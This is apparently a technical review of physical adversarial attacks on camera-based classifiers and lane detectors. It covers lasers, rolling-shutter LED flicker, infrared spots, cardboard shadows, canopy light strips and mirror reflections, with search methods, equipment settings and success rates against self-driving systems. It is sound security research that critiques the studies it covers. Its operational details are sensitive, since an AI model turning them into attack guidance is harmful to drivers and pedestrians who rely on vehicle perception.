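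A detailed projector pattern has many thousands of adjustable values, and many combinations of them are physically impossible. With a laser pointer, the attacker can limit the search to the available colours and widths, so any beam the search finds can be made. There are so few settings that the attacker can also search by trial and error, without the model's weights.

The attacker still has to reproduce the settings accurately. A person can't hold a laser pointer at exactly the computed angle, so Duan and colleagues also ran the search on rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the picture to find a range of angles that worked.

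With few settings to adjust, the attacker also has less control over which wrong label the classifier gives. Man and colleagues measured this in simulation on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Patterns of 3 by 3 blocks always caused an error, but the success rate for a chosen label fell sharply with 10 by 10 blocks or fewer. Duan and colleagues attempted only untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success.

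The laser attack requires almost no knowledge of the camera, only a picture from roughly its viewpoint and access to the classifier's scores. It works best in poor light. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with moving scenes. Training the classifier on images with random beams reduced the attack's digital success rate only to 77.2%, but tripled the number of queries the attack needed.

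### Flicker that only the camera records

Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes each row of the picture slightly later than the row above. If the light changes meanwhile, different rows record different amounts of light. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) lit objects with LEDs that flickered too fast for people to notice, and the flicker put coloured stripes across the photographs.

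Their phone took about 10 microseconds to read each row and had 3,024 rows, so one sweep lasted about 30 milliseconds. Suppose a lamp is on for one millisecond and off for the next. A person sees steady light, because 500 cycles a second is far above the 50 to 90 that the eye can follow. The camera starts 100 new rows in each millisecond, so the picture has about 15 bright stripes and 15 dark ones, each roughly 100 rows high.

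The contrast between the stripes depends on the exposure time. If the lamp's intensity at time $t$ is $h(t)$, and row $y$ starts its exposure at time $s_y$ and collects light for a time $T$, the row receives the average

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{T}\int_{s_y}^{s_y+T} h(t)\,dt$$

The pixel values in that row equal those under ambient light alone, plus $g(y)$ times what the lamp would add at full power. For the lamp in the example, the averages are:

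| Exposure time | Darkest rows | Brightest rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 second (0.5 ms) | 0% | 100% |
| 1/750 second (1.33 ms) | 25% | 75% |
| 1/250 second (4 ms) | 50% | 50% |

At an exposure of 1/250 of a second, every row collects light from exactly two full cycles, and the stripes disappear. A slower flicker would bring the stripes back, but they would be fewer and broader. At 90 cycles a second, fewer than three would fit in the picture.

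The real signal was irregular, with separate values for red, green and blue, each held for 120 microseconds. Sayles and colleagues computed it with gradients, using a model of the shutter. Because they did not know when the camera would start a picture, they used expectation over transformation again, averaging over all possible starting points.

ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken at 1/2000 of a second and in 72% of 194 taken at 1/750. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. It also could not produce just any label, so the team first ran a short untargeted attack to see which wrong labels the stripes tended to produce, then chose targets from those. Even so, simulated success ranged from 99% when the target for a mug was "perfume" to 35% when the target for a rifle was "binoculars".

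The attacker needs to know the camera's row-reading time, exposure and resolution, and can prepare a signal for each common exposure setting. The attack does not work on a camera that exposes all its rows at once. It works better in dim rooms, where the LEDs provide a larger share of the light. The team set the exposure themselves, but a camera on automatic exposure would usually lengthen it in a dim room, which weakens the stripes.

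### Keeping the stripes in place

In a video, the stripes drift. If the phone in the example records a frame every 33.3 milliseconds (30 frames a second) and the light signal repeats every 30.7 milliseconds, each frame starts 2.6 milliseconds further into the signal than the last, and the stripes move by about 260 rows. The label may change from frame to frame, which could alert the car's software to a fault.

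In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) added a pause after each repeat of the signal to match the camera's frame rate. Because the sign moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches, their system, GhostStripe, tracks the car and adjusts the signal to fit the rows that the sign occupies.

The simpler version of GhostStripe needs no equipment on the car. It doesn't detect when each frame begins, so the attacker can hold the stripes steady but cannot choose how high in the image they appear or which wrong label they cause. In outdoor tests, it succeeded in up to 94% of frames. A targeted version reached up to 97%, but it needs a sensor clipped to the camera's power wire, which a dishonest mechanic might install. Both figures are best results with a camera from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo driving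 system. The attacker must also know the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, and have a copy of the classifier.

### Infrared spots on a sign

Camera makers usually add a filter to block infrared light, which distorts colours. Some cars use cameras without this filter to see better at night. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at road signs. People saw an ordinary sign, but cameras without the filter recorded a purple, magenta or orange spot, because infrared leaks through the colour filters on the sensor. The team believe the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack an infrared filter, but carmakers rarely publish such details, so it is hard to know how many cars are vulnerable.

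This attack also has few settings: the spot's diameter, its two position coordinates and the laser's power. The team photographed real spots at various sizes and powers, then used a network designed for slow-motion video to fill in the sizes and powers in between. They used a classifier's scores to search for the best combination of settings.

Sato and colleagues compared their chosen spots with randomly placed ones. Indoors, the chosen spots succeeded every time against all the networks in the main test. On stop signs, random spots succeeded at most 20% of the time, so choosing the spots made a large difference. On speed limit signs, they succeeded between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the network.

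In outdoor tests, a car approached the signs from 12 metres away at up to 13 km/h. The classifiers misread the speed limit sign in at least 99% of frames. They misread the stop sign in 85% to 100% of frames at night and about 80% to 100% by day. The wrong label often differed from the one in the simulation, so the attacker could not reliably choose which error the classifiers made.

Attacks on the stop sign also transferred less well to other networks and distances. Spots computed for small classifiers never fooled the larger ResNet-50 or DenseNet121. A spot computed for YOLOv3 at 6 metres worked every time at that distance and never at 4, 5 or 7 metres.

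A narrow laser beam spreads little, so 26 milliwatts was enough to attack a speed limit sign from 25 metres away. Daylight required more power, so at 982 lux the team moved the laser to 1.5 metres from the sign and used up to 226 milliwatts. They expect strong sunshine to require more than 500 milliwatts, which they considered too dangerous to test.

An infrared filter stops the attack, but these cameras omit it because it would remove their night vision. Sato and colleagues instead tried to detect the attack from the grainy texture of reflected laser light. In a small test, this detected 96% of attacked images by day and 92% at night, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.7% of clean ones.

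Later infrared attacks have been tested under a wider range of conditions. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* reports an average success rate above 90% at almost all the camera positions tested, and includes tests driving past a sign at up to 30 km/h. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) replaces the laser with a fast-spinning infrared display, so the attacker can change the pattern or trigger it on demand.

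## Shadows, 2022

Daylight weakens the effect of projectors and lasers, but a shadow gets stronger as the sun gets brighter. An attacker can darken part of a road sign by fixing a piece of cardboard between it and the sun. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for shadows that make sign classifiers fail. They argued that people easily notice laser beams and projected patterns because these look artificial, whereas shadows are common.

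### A shadow as a change in lightness

To compute the attack, the team had to predict how a shadow would look in a photograph. They borrowed an assumption from research on removing shadows from pictures: a shadow changes how light a surface looks but not its colour. They therefore used LAB, a colour system with three values per pixel. L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. A runs from green to red, and B from blue to yellow.

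They checked the assumption on 400 photographs from SBU Shadow, a public collection. On average, the L value in shadow was 0.43 times the value outside it. The ratio was 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B, with standard deviations of only 0.05 and 0.07. The lower B means the shadows were slightly bluer, presumably because light from the blue sky still reached them.

The simulated shadow is a triangle $P$, cut off at the edge of the sign by a mask $M$ that marks which pixels belong to the sign. Inside it, the program multiplies the lightness by the shadow coefficient $k$ and leaves the other two values alone:

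$$(L, A, B) \rightarrow (kL, A, B) \quad \text{for pixels in } P \cap M$$

Take a white area with a lightness of 90. At $k = 0.43$ it falls to 38.7. Except in very dark areas, luminance (the amount of light coming from the surface) is proportional to $(L+16)^3$, so it falls by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{90 + 16}{38.7 + 16}\right)^3 \approx 7.3$$

In an ordinary 8-bit image, the white drops from about 226 to about 91. This is a very large perturbation, and it can seem harmless only because people are used to shadows.

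For a shadow to cut the light on a sign sevenfold, the sun must light the sign about six times as strongly as the sky and surroundings do, which is realistic on a clear day. This contrast is nearly as high as the 7.7 that Lovisotto and colleagues' projector could achieve at 120 lux, though the projector was almost useless in sunshine.

The model is only approximate. A real shadow removes the same fraction of the light from every matt surface it covers, but multiplying L by 0.43 reduces luminance by a factor of 7.3 on the white area and only 5.5 on a medium tone with a lightness of 50. The coefficient $k$ also varies with the light source, the material and the camera, so Zhong and colleagues measure it by casting a trial shadow on the real sign before computing an attack. Setting $k$ above 1 does not realistically simulate added light.

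### Searching without gradients

With the darkness fixed, a triangular shadow has only six adjustable numbers, the two coordinates of each corner. The attacker can see the classifier's scores but not its weights, and looks for the triangle that most reduces the score of the correct label.

The team first tried to estimate gradients by shifting the coordinates slightly and measuring the change in the score. The estimates tended to be close to zero or enormous. They thought this was probably because the coordinates are whole numbers and each pixel is either inside the shadow or outside it. If a corner moves slightly and no pixel crosses the edge, the score doesn't change and the estimated gradient is zero. If one pixel crosses, the score jumps, and dividing that jump by a tiny movement gives a huge gradient.

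They switched to particle swarm optimization, a method inspired by the way flocks of birds search for food. Each "particle" is one candidate triangle, written as a list $u$ of six coordinates, and has a velocity $v$. The program tries all the candidates on the classifier, then moves each one according to its own best position so far, $p$, and the best position any of them has found, $g$. In the method's standard form, the update is

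$$v \leftarrow wv + c_1 r_1 (p - u) + c_2 r_2 (g - u), \qquad u \leftarrow u + v$$

where $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The search stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. If it runs out of steps first, the program starts again with new random triangles, up to five runs in total. Allowing 100 runs raised the success rates by only one to three percentage points.

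To attack a real sign, the team added expectation over transformation. They scored each triangle by its average effect on the original picture and ten copies with random changes in resolution, brightness, perspective, motion blur and $k$. Each candidate therefore requires 11 queries instead of one.

Shadows give the attacker too few options to choose a wrong label in advance, so the first stage accepts any error, such as "speed limit 35" for a 25 sign. A second stage runs the swarm again to maximize the average score of that wrong label. This is meant to defeat the majority vote over many frames that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017, which fails if most frames contain the same error.

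### Results on digital images

Zhong and colleagues added simulated shadows of different strengths to the LISA and GTSRB test images. The classifiers they attacked had the same two small network designs that Eykholt and colleagues used. Any wrong label counted as a success. The second column gives the drop in luminance on a white area with a lightness of 90. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

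| $k$ | Drop in luminance | Success, LISA-CNN | Success, GTSRB-CNN | Queries, LISA-CNN | Queries, GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30-fold | 100.00% | 97.37% | 27 | 98 |
| 0.30 | 15-fold | 99.73% | 95.14% | 38 | 113 |
| 0.43 | 7.3-fold | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91 | 127 |
| 0.55 | 4.2-fold | 93.18% | 84.25% | 169 | 188 |
| 0.70 | 2.4-fold | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293 | 343 |

Even a faint shadow fooled each network on roughly two thirds or more of the images. Increasing the number of edges from three to nine raised the success rate from 97.95% to 99.59% on LISA-CNN and from 90.80% to 97.59% on GTSRB-CNN. The team still used triangles because shadows with many edges look less natural and are harder to make.

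The success rates were calculated over all test images except those in which the sign was already dark or in shadow, so they apply only to well-lit signs. The cut-off was an average lightness of 120, evidently on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 47 out of 100. Images that the networks mislabelled even without a shadow also counted as successes, but this can have added at most one percentage point, since both networks labelled at least 99% of clean images correctly.

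The experiment lacked a control with randomly placed shadows, so it is unclear how much the search contributed to the misclassifications. The swarm starts from random triangles, and at $k = 0.20$ the attack on LISA-CNN needed only 27 queries on average, so many of the images were probably misclassified under one of the first few triangles tried.

The program also ran its queries digitally, by darkening a stored photograph and reading the classifier's scores, which a car on the road does not expose.

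*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the networks' weakness. People recognise a sign by its outline and the edges of its symbols, which remain visible in shadow. Wang and colleagues examined which pixels most affected a network's output and concluded that it relied on features inside the sign, but not necessarily on the text or the boundary. They then retrained networks on shadowed images with an added edge map. These networks resisted many more attacks than networks trained on shadowed images alone, which supports the explanation.

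### One sign outdoors and four in a stairwell

For the outdoor test, Zhong and colleagues used cardboard to cast a shadow on a US "speed limit 25" sign and filmed it in daylight while moving the camera closer. The classifier misread all 220 frames. It labeled 211 of them (95.91%) "speed limit 35", so a majority vote across the frames would also have given the wrong limit.

The 220 frames all come from one approach to one sign, so they are not independent trials. The team drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so the test did not include a detector. They gave no error rate for the same approach without the shadow.

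The indoor tests took place in a dark stairwell. The team put each sign on the landing between two floors, fixed a flashlight on the upper floor to cast the shadow, and filmed while walking up. Each video had 100 frames.

| Limit on the sign | Frames misread, out of 100 | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | Read as a 35 sign in 88 frames |
| 30 | 100 | Read as a 35 sign in 93 frames |
| 35 | 95 | Read as a 30 sign in 71 frames |
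| 45 | 100 | Read as "signal ahead" in 76 frames |

All the physical tests used speed limit signs, some of which differ by a single digit. In four of the five videos, including the outdoor one, the most common error was reading the sign as a different speed limit. None of the tests shows whether a real shadow can make a classifier miss a stop sign.

The stairwell was also ideal for the attack because it had one strong lamp and little other light. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is difficult in weak light or with several light sources, because the shadow becomes too faint. On an overcast day, light comes from the whole sky and a piece of cardboard casts hardly any shadow.

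The shadow's edge also blurs with distance, because the sun is about half a degree wide in the sky. The blur grows by about 9 mm for every metre that the light travels from the cardboard to the sign. The edge is fairly sharp at one metre, but at five metres the blur is nearly 5 cm wide, which is more than two pixels when a sign 60 cm across fills a 32-pixel image. The simulated triangles have hard edges, so the attacker has to put the cardboard close to the sign or include the blur in the simulation.

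### A shadow timed by the sun

The shadow of a fixed piece of cardboard moves during the day. Zhong and colleagues proposed using this for a "scheduled attack", in which the shadow is harmless most of the time but fools the classifier at a chosen hour, such as the morning rush.

They tested the idea only in simulation, using images of eight German speed limit signs. They assumed the signs faced south at a latitude of 45 degrees, with the cardboard one metre in front. For each sign, they computed a shadow for 8:30 in the morning, worked out the cardboard shape that would cast it, and used the sun's position to redraw the shadow for every second from 8:25 to 8:35. All eight attacks worked at the scheduled time and lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one example, the classifier read a "30" sign as "80" from 8:28:07 to 8:30:06, then as "20" until 8:30:52. It read the sign correctly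 before and after the attack.

The geometry explains why the attack lasts only minutes. At an equinox, the shadow of a point at distance $d$ in front of a south-facing sign falls

$$x = \frac{d \tan H}{\sin \varphi}$$

to the side, where $\varphi$ is the latitude and $H$ is the sun's angle from its noon position, which changes by 15 degrees an hour. At 8:30 solar time $H$ is 52.5 degrees, and with the cardboard one metre away the shadow moves about 1.7 cm a minute. That is close to one pixel a minute for a 60 cm sign in a 32-pixel image.

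Zhong and colleagues expected the attack to work again at the same time on later days if the weather stayed much the same. But the sun's path changes quickly around an equinox, and in this arrangement the shadow at 8:30 shifts by about 2 cm sideways and 2 cm vertically each day. The attacker would then have to adjust the cardboard every few days, although around a solstice it could stay in place for longer.

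### Repeating the attack on other signs and networks

Later papers have often reused the method, but mostly on digital images. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (October 2026), a study of attacks on shared programmable chips, still used it this way. Wang and colleagues took their undefended success rates from Zhong and colleagues' GTSRB results, so those rates are not an independent check.

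Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, applied the shadow attack to five US signs from Google Street View. The original attack needs a separate mask for each picture, because a sign's outline changes with the viewing angle. Etim and Szefer used edge detection to generate the masks automatically. LISA-CNN misread all five shadowed signs, with 78% to 94% confidence. It labelled three of them (a stop sign, a merge sign and a right-turn sign) as "pedestrian crossing". The shadows were again simulated, but the attack also worked on pictures from outside the LISA collection.

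Larger networks are less vulnerable to shadows computed for the small ones. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, generated shadowed images against GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN and then showed them to four other networks. These are the shares of images labelled correctly:

| Network | German signs, clean | German signs, shadow | US signs, clean | US signs, shadow |
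|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 61.4% | 99.3% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1% | 56.7% | 98.6% | 58.4% |
| Swin-T | 99.5% | 71.1% | 98.7% | 60.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 68.1% | 98.9% | 60.2% |

The shadows caused errors on 29% to 43% of the images, compared with over 90% on the networks that Zhong and colleagues attacked directly. There was no control using random shadows, so it is again unclear how many of these errors came from the search rather than from the presence of any dark triangle. Patches made with Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method transferred better, reducing every network's accuracy more than the shadows did on both sets of signs. The 2026 team physically tested only the patches.

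*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported a much larger drop in accuracy for one network. Under shadow, a small vision transformer (a network that compares patches of the image with one another instead of sliding filters across it) fell from 96.2% to 23.1%. A YOLOv5 classifier fell from 94.9% to 55.8%, while vision-language models that the team had trained on signs kept accuracies of 79% to 91%.

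Some of the two papers' figures may be unreliable. The 2025 paper lists how six standard defences changed the small transformer's accuracy under shadow. Five of these changes match, to two decimal places, the 2026 paper's figures for Swin-T, a different network, so at least one of the papers probably contains an error. The 2025 paper also gives GTSRB-CNN's accuracy under Zhong and colleagues' attack as 1.77%, but the original success rates imply 9.53% for that network and 1.77% for LISA-CNN.

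### Shadows compared with other changes of light

Shadows did much less damage to networks that recognise everyday objects. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, ran the attack on four versions of CLIP, a network that labels a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They used 300 photographs from the COCO collection. For comparison, they also relit the same photographs with image-generating software, placing the light sources at random. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) later used the same photographs to test a triangle of coloured light and repeated the earlier shadow figures. The table shows the percentage of photographs labelled correctly:

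| Network | Clean | Optimised shadow | Random relighting | Optimised coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97 | 84 | 71 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP | 98 | 82 | 81 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98 | 95 | 93 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93 | 79 | 67 | 11 |

Random relighting caused more errors than an optimised shadow on all four networks. Relighting was the larger change because it altered the whole picture, but the result shows that a dark triangle has little effect on these models.

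The coloured triangle was far more effective, probably in part because its colour could be adjusted, while a shadow can only darken. The size of the search may also have mattered. The coloured attack tried 50 candidates in each of up to 200 rounds, a maximum of 10,000 queries, while Zhong and colleagues' successful attacks on signs had needed about 100 queries on average.

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rate how natural the images looked on a four-point scale. The clean photographs scored 3.65, the randomly relit ones 2.24 to 2.56, and the shadowed ones 1.78 to 2.11. This is some evidence against the claim that the shadows look natural, but a language model's rating is a poor substitute for a driver's, and the photographs were not of road signs. Zhong and colleagues had not tested whether people noticed their shadows.

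### Strips of sunlight on the road

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* uses the bright gaps in a shadow instead of the shadow itself. The attacker puts up a canopy on private land beside a road. The canopy shades the road, but sunlight passes through two long holes in it and forms bright strips that a driver-assistance system may mistake for lane markings. The attack targets lane detectors, which find the lines on a road, rather than classifiers.

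*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes each strip by its length, width, angle and distance from the real line. A genetic algorithm searches for the combination of these values that makes a detector label the largest fraction of the strip as a lane marking. The researchers ran the search on three lane detectors to find strips that fooled all of them, so that an attacker would not need to know which detector a car uses.

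The canopy can stand some distance from the road when the sun is low. If $h$ is its height, $L_c$ its length, $\alpha$ the sun's height above the horizon and $\beta$ the angle between the sun's direction and the canopy's, the shadow reaches

$$\frac{h}{\tan \alpha} + L_c \cos \beta$$

along the ground. A 5-metre canopy mounted 10 metres up and aligned with the sun casts a shadow of about 15 metres when the sun is at 45 degrees, and 62 metres when it is at 10 degrees. The attack works best where the road runs north to south and the property faces east or west.

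In simulated drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, the strips sent the car off its path in up to 100% of runs. In a test with a real car steered by a Comma 3X, an add-on lane-keeping device, the car left its lane and hit a barrier. In a separate study with simulated driving, 83.6% of participants did not notice the strips.

The paper attributes the attack's success to software that removes shadows from the image before line detection, and so treats bright areas inside a shadow as unshaded road or markings. That may contribute, but a bright strip on dark tarmac looks like a painted line anyway, so the results hold even if this explanation is wrong.

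Blur limits this attack more than the one on signs. With a canopy 10 metres up and the sun at 45 degrees, the light travels about 14 metres to the road, so the edges of each strip blur by about 13 cm, roughly the width of a painted line. Holes narrower than that would mainly make the strips dimmer. A lower canopy would give sharper strips but cast a shorter shadow, so it would have to stand closer to the road.

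## Reflected sunlight, headlights and flashlights, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, three teams reversed the shadow attack by brightening part of an object instead of darkening it, using lamps, flashlights or sunlight from a mirror. Reflected sunlight avoids the main weakness of projectors because it gets stronger as daylight does. One of the teams argued that classifiers may also fail this way without an attack, since windows and headlights cast light on road signs every day.

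### Why added light is not a shadow in reverse

Zhong and colleagues simulated a shadow by lowering a surface's lightness without changing its colour. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, tried the same method to simulate light and compared the result with a photograph of a sign under a real spot of light. The simulation did not reproduce a change in the saturation of the red paint or the reflections on the black paint.

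A simple model shows where both effects come from. Suppose the sign already receives light $E_0$ and the attacker adds $E$. The paint reflects a fraction $\rho_c$ of the light of colour $c$, and its glossy surface sends a further fraction $s$ of the added light straight to the camera. The camera then records

$$g_c = \min\big(1,\; \rho_c (E_0 + E) + sE\big)$$

on a scale where 1 is the brightest value it can store.

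Added light can push a colour channel to its upper limit, which a shadow never does because it only lowers $E_0$. For example, if red paint gives 0.50 in the red channel and 0.04 in green and blue, five times as much light would give 2.5 and 0.20, but the red value stops at 1. In an ordinary image file, the colour changes from about (186, 59, 59) to (255, 123, 123), so the red turns pink. The glossy reflection has the lamp's colour whatever the paint underneath, so black lettering can turn grey from one camera position and stay black from another.

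Road signs also have a retroreflective coating, in which glass beads or tiny prisms send light back towards its source. A flashlight next to the camera therefore makes a sign look far brighter than the same flashlight across the road. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, note that even advanced rendering software such as Blender doesn't simulate this by default, so they had to photograph real samples of the material to model it.

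A mirror attack is stronger on a sign that faces away from the sun. On a clear day, direct sun lights a surface about six times as strongly as the sky does. If skylight is 1 unit, a mirror that returns 90% of the sunlight at a similar angle raises the light on a sunlit sign from 7 units to 12.4, a ratio of 1.8. On a sign facing away from the sun, it raises the light from 1 unit to 6.4, a ratio of 6.4. Lovisotto and colleagues' projector could reach a ratio of only 1.04 on a sunny day.

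### Coloured polygons

Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Catoptric Light*, simulated reflected ("catoptric") light by laying a single-colour polygon over the image. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better candidates, chose the polygon's corners, colour and intensity using only the classifier's scores. With triangles at an intensity of 0.6, the attack made ResNet-50 misclassify 87.9% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs it had previously labelled correctly, using about 185 queries on average.

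For the physical tests, Hu and Shi lit objects with coloured lamps and photographed them with an iPhone. All 30 indoor attempts succeeded, as did 83.5% of 103 outdoor attempts on a street sign. They present the method as a night-time counterpart to the shadow attack, so the outdoor figure doesn't show that the method works in sunshine. One of the 27 colours in their digital tests was black, which no lamp can produce, and it caused errors on 73.9% of the images.

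### A mirror, a coloured sheet and a paper cut-out

In *RFLA* (2023), Wang, Yao and colleagues attacked image classifiers with reflected sunlight. They put a transparent coloured sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a mirror to give the light a chosen colour and shape. They used a flashlight when there was no sun.

They described every shape by points on a circle. The program picks a centre $(x, y)$, a radius $r$ and an angle $a$, which give one point on the circle and the point directly opposite:

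$$(x + r\sin a,\; y + r\cos a) \quad \text{and} \quad (x - r\sin a,\; y - r\cos a)$$

These two points make a line. A second angle adds one more corner for a triangle, or two opposite corners for a rectangle, and a third angle allows pentagons and hexagons. The program sorts the corners so that the edges don't cross. Setting the corners by angle avoids the constraints needed when every corner can move freely, but it limits the shapes. For example, every triangle has a right angle because two of its corners are at opposite ends of a diameter.

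Including three numbers for colour and one for opacity, a line takes eight numbers to describe, a triangle or rectangle nine, and a pentagon or hexagon ten. The team searched for these values with particle swarm optimization, which Zhong and colleagues had used for shadows. Their version tries 50 shapes on each of 50 circles. It adds a third pull to the usual two on each candidate, towards the circle whose shapes did best in total. The search runs for up to 200 rounds, which allows hundreds of thousands of queries on an image that is hard to fool.

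On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and six networks, triangles changed the label in 98.0% of cases on average, hexagons in 99.5% and lines in about 78%. A version designed to produce a particular wrong label succeeded in only 21% of cases, which Wang and colleagues attributed to using a single flat colour. On 200 stop signs, all the shapes with three or more corners succeeded every time against GTSRB-CNN. Against LISA-CNN, the success rate rose from 68.5% with triangles to 97.5% with hexagons, perhaps because hexagons cover more of the sign.

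The digital attack allowed changes that light cannot make. It mixes the chosen colour into the picture at up to 70% opacity, so a blue shape removes most of the red from a white wall, while real blue light would leave the red in place. White is the only colour that never darkens a pixel in this model, and white triangles alone had an average success rate of 95.1%, so the attack did not depend on darkening pixels. But even white brightens dark areas too much. At 70% opacity it raises a pixel value of 100 to about 209, which takes five times as much light, and a nearly black value of 20 to about 185, which takes more than a hundred times as much.

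### The daylight test

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to compute rectangles for six digital photographs. They then printed the photographs and directed light of eight colours onto the prints, using white light and one colour from each of seven plastic sheets. Because the reflected light did not match the colour of the sheet, they had measured it beforehand and limited the search for rectangles to the measured colours. They took 48 pictures with each light source from 2 metres away. Sunlight changed the label in 39 of them (81.25%) and the flashlight in 42 (87.5%).

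The attack's success rates on VGG16 and DenseNet-121 were exactly the same as on ResNet-50, although the patterns were not made for those two networks. In the digital tests, rectangles computed on ResNet-50 had fooled them only about 44% of the time. Hu and Shi's results show a similar gap, with 47% of the digital images that fooled ResNet-50 also fooling ResNet-101, compared with 98% of the physical ones. Both teams treat this as evidence that the attack transfers well. It could also mean that the real light was so strong, or changed the scene so much, that its exact shape and position hardly mattered. A control with the same light in random places would distinguish between these explanations, but neither team reports one.

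*RFLA* also shows photographs of a stop sign that GTSRB-CNN classified as "speed limit 30", "yield" or "road work" under reflected light, but gives no success rate. On a real road the attacker would have to keep turning the mirror, because the sun moves by up to a quarter of a degree a minute, which shifts the spot from a fixed mirror 10 metres away by about 4 cm. Wang and colleagues expect fog and rain to weaken the attack.

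### A network that learns the effect of light

Hsiao and colleagues did not write down a formula for light at all. They trained a network, the light generator $G$, on pairs of pictures of the same sign with and without a spot of light. It receives the clean picture $x$ and a mask $M$ that marks the lit area, and predicts the change:

$$x_{sim} = x + G(x, M)$$

Training reduces the average squared difference between $x_{sim}$ and the real lit picture. Like Huang and Ling's PCNet, the generator can learn effects that are hard to model, such as gloss, if the training pictures contain them.

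For the digital experiments, the team chose four images from each class of GTSRB and LISA and adjusted the colours inside a spot by hand until it looked like natural light. They then repeated this with 100 random spots per image. The digital results depend on the team's judgement of what natural light looks like.

For a real sign, they filmed the scene once without the light and once with it. Software compared the two videos pixel by pixel and marked the pixels whose colour had changed most. Black lettering hardly changed even when lit, so the team blurred the result to fill in the gaps. They then continued training the generator on a 20-second video of each target sign. This replaces the random variations of expectation over transformation with measurements of one particular scene, but the attacker has to shine a light on the sign before the attack begins.

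### Estimating slopes from queries

A round spot has three adjustable numbers, the two coordinates of its centre $(m, n)$ and its radius $r$. Hsiao and colleagues looked for the spot that most increased the classifier's loss. They used zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the slope of a function from its values alone. The program shifts one number slightly, asks the classifier for its scores again and divides the change in loss by the shift. It does the same for the other two numbers and then moves a fixed distance $\gamma$ in the steepest direction:

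$$(m, n, r) \leftarrow (m, n, r) + \gamma\, \frac{(\delta_m, \delta_n, \delta_r)}{\|(\delta_m, \delta_n, \delta_r)\|}$$

As a made-up example, suppose the loss is 0.40. It becomes 0.46 when the spot moves one pixel right, 0.38 when it moves one pixel down, and 0.48 when the radius grows by one pixel. The slopes are 0.06, −0.02 and 0.08. With $\gamma = 2$, the program moves the spot 1.2 pixels right and 0.4 up, and makes the radius 1.6 pixels larger. Each step uses four queries, one for the current spot and one for each of the three changes, so 120 queries allow about 30 steps.

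Zhong and colleagues had stopped using slopes because theirs were usually close to zero or enormous. The new method handles enormous slopes by making every move the same length, and if the slopes are close to zero, it starts again from a random spot. In its developers' comparison, this search began slightly worse than particle swarms and random restarts but reached a higher loss as the number of queries grew.

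### Success at 120 queries

The team attacked LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, along with a more accurate classifier for each set of signs. They called images with an average lightness between 10 and 30 on the 0 to 100 scale "night" and those above 60 "day", and left out the rest. Any wrong label counted as a success.

| Signs | Network | Clean accuracy | 40 queries | 120 queries | 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
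| German, day | GTSRB-CNN | 91.5% | 50.4% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| German, day | Second network | 98.5% | 49.2% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| German, night | GTSRB-CNN | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| German, night | Second network | 98.8% | 85.6% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| US, day | LISA-CNN | 99.9% | 76.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| US, day | Second network | 99.9% | 63.8% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| US, night | LISA-CNN | 99.2% | 76.1% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
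| US, night | Second network | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Dark images were easier to attack in all four comparisons. Hsiao and colleagues state that the US signs do not follow this trend, and suggest that the many night pictures in LISA had prepared the networks for dark images. That fits LISA-CNN, where the attack's success rate differs by only 5 points, but for the second US network it rises from 73.0% on day images to 98.8% on dark ones. The day figures for GTSRB-CNN may include mistakes that the attack didn't cause, since the network misread 8.5% of those images without any added light and the team doesn't say whether it excluded them.

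They also compared shapes on about 100 images from each collection, again with 120 queries:

| Shape | German signs | US signs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 81.3% | 63.2% | 7 |
| Ellipse | 82.3% | 50.5% | 46 to 49 |
| Triangle | 68.8% | 29.5% | 29 to 31 |
| Four-sided | 78.1% | 40.0% | 49 to 52 |
| Five-sided | 79.2% | 43.1% | 85 to 87 |

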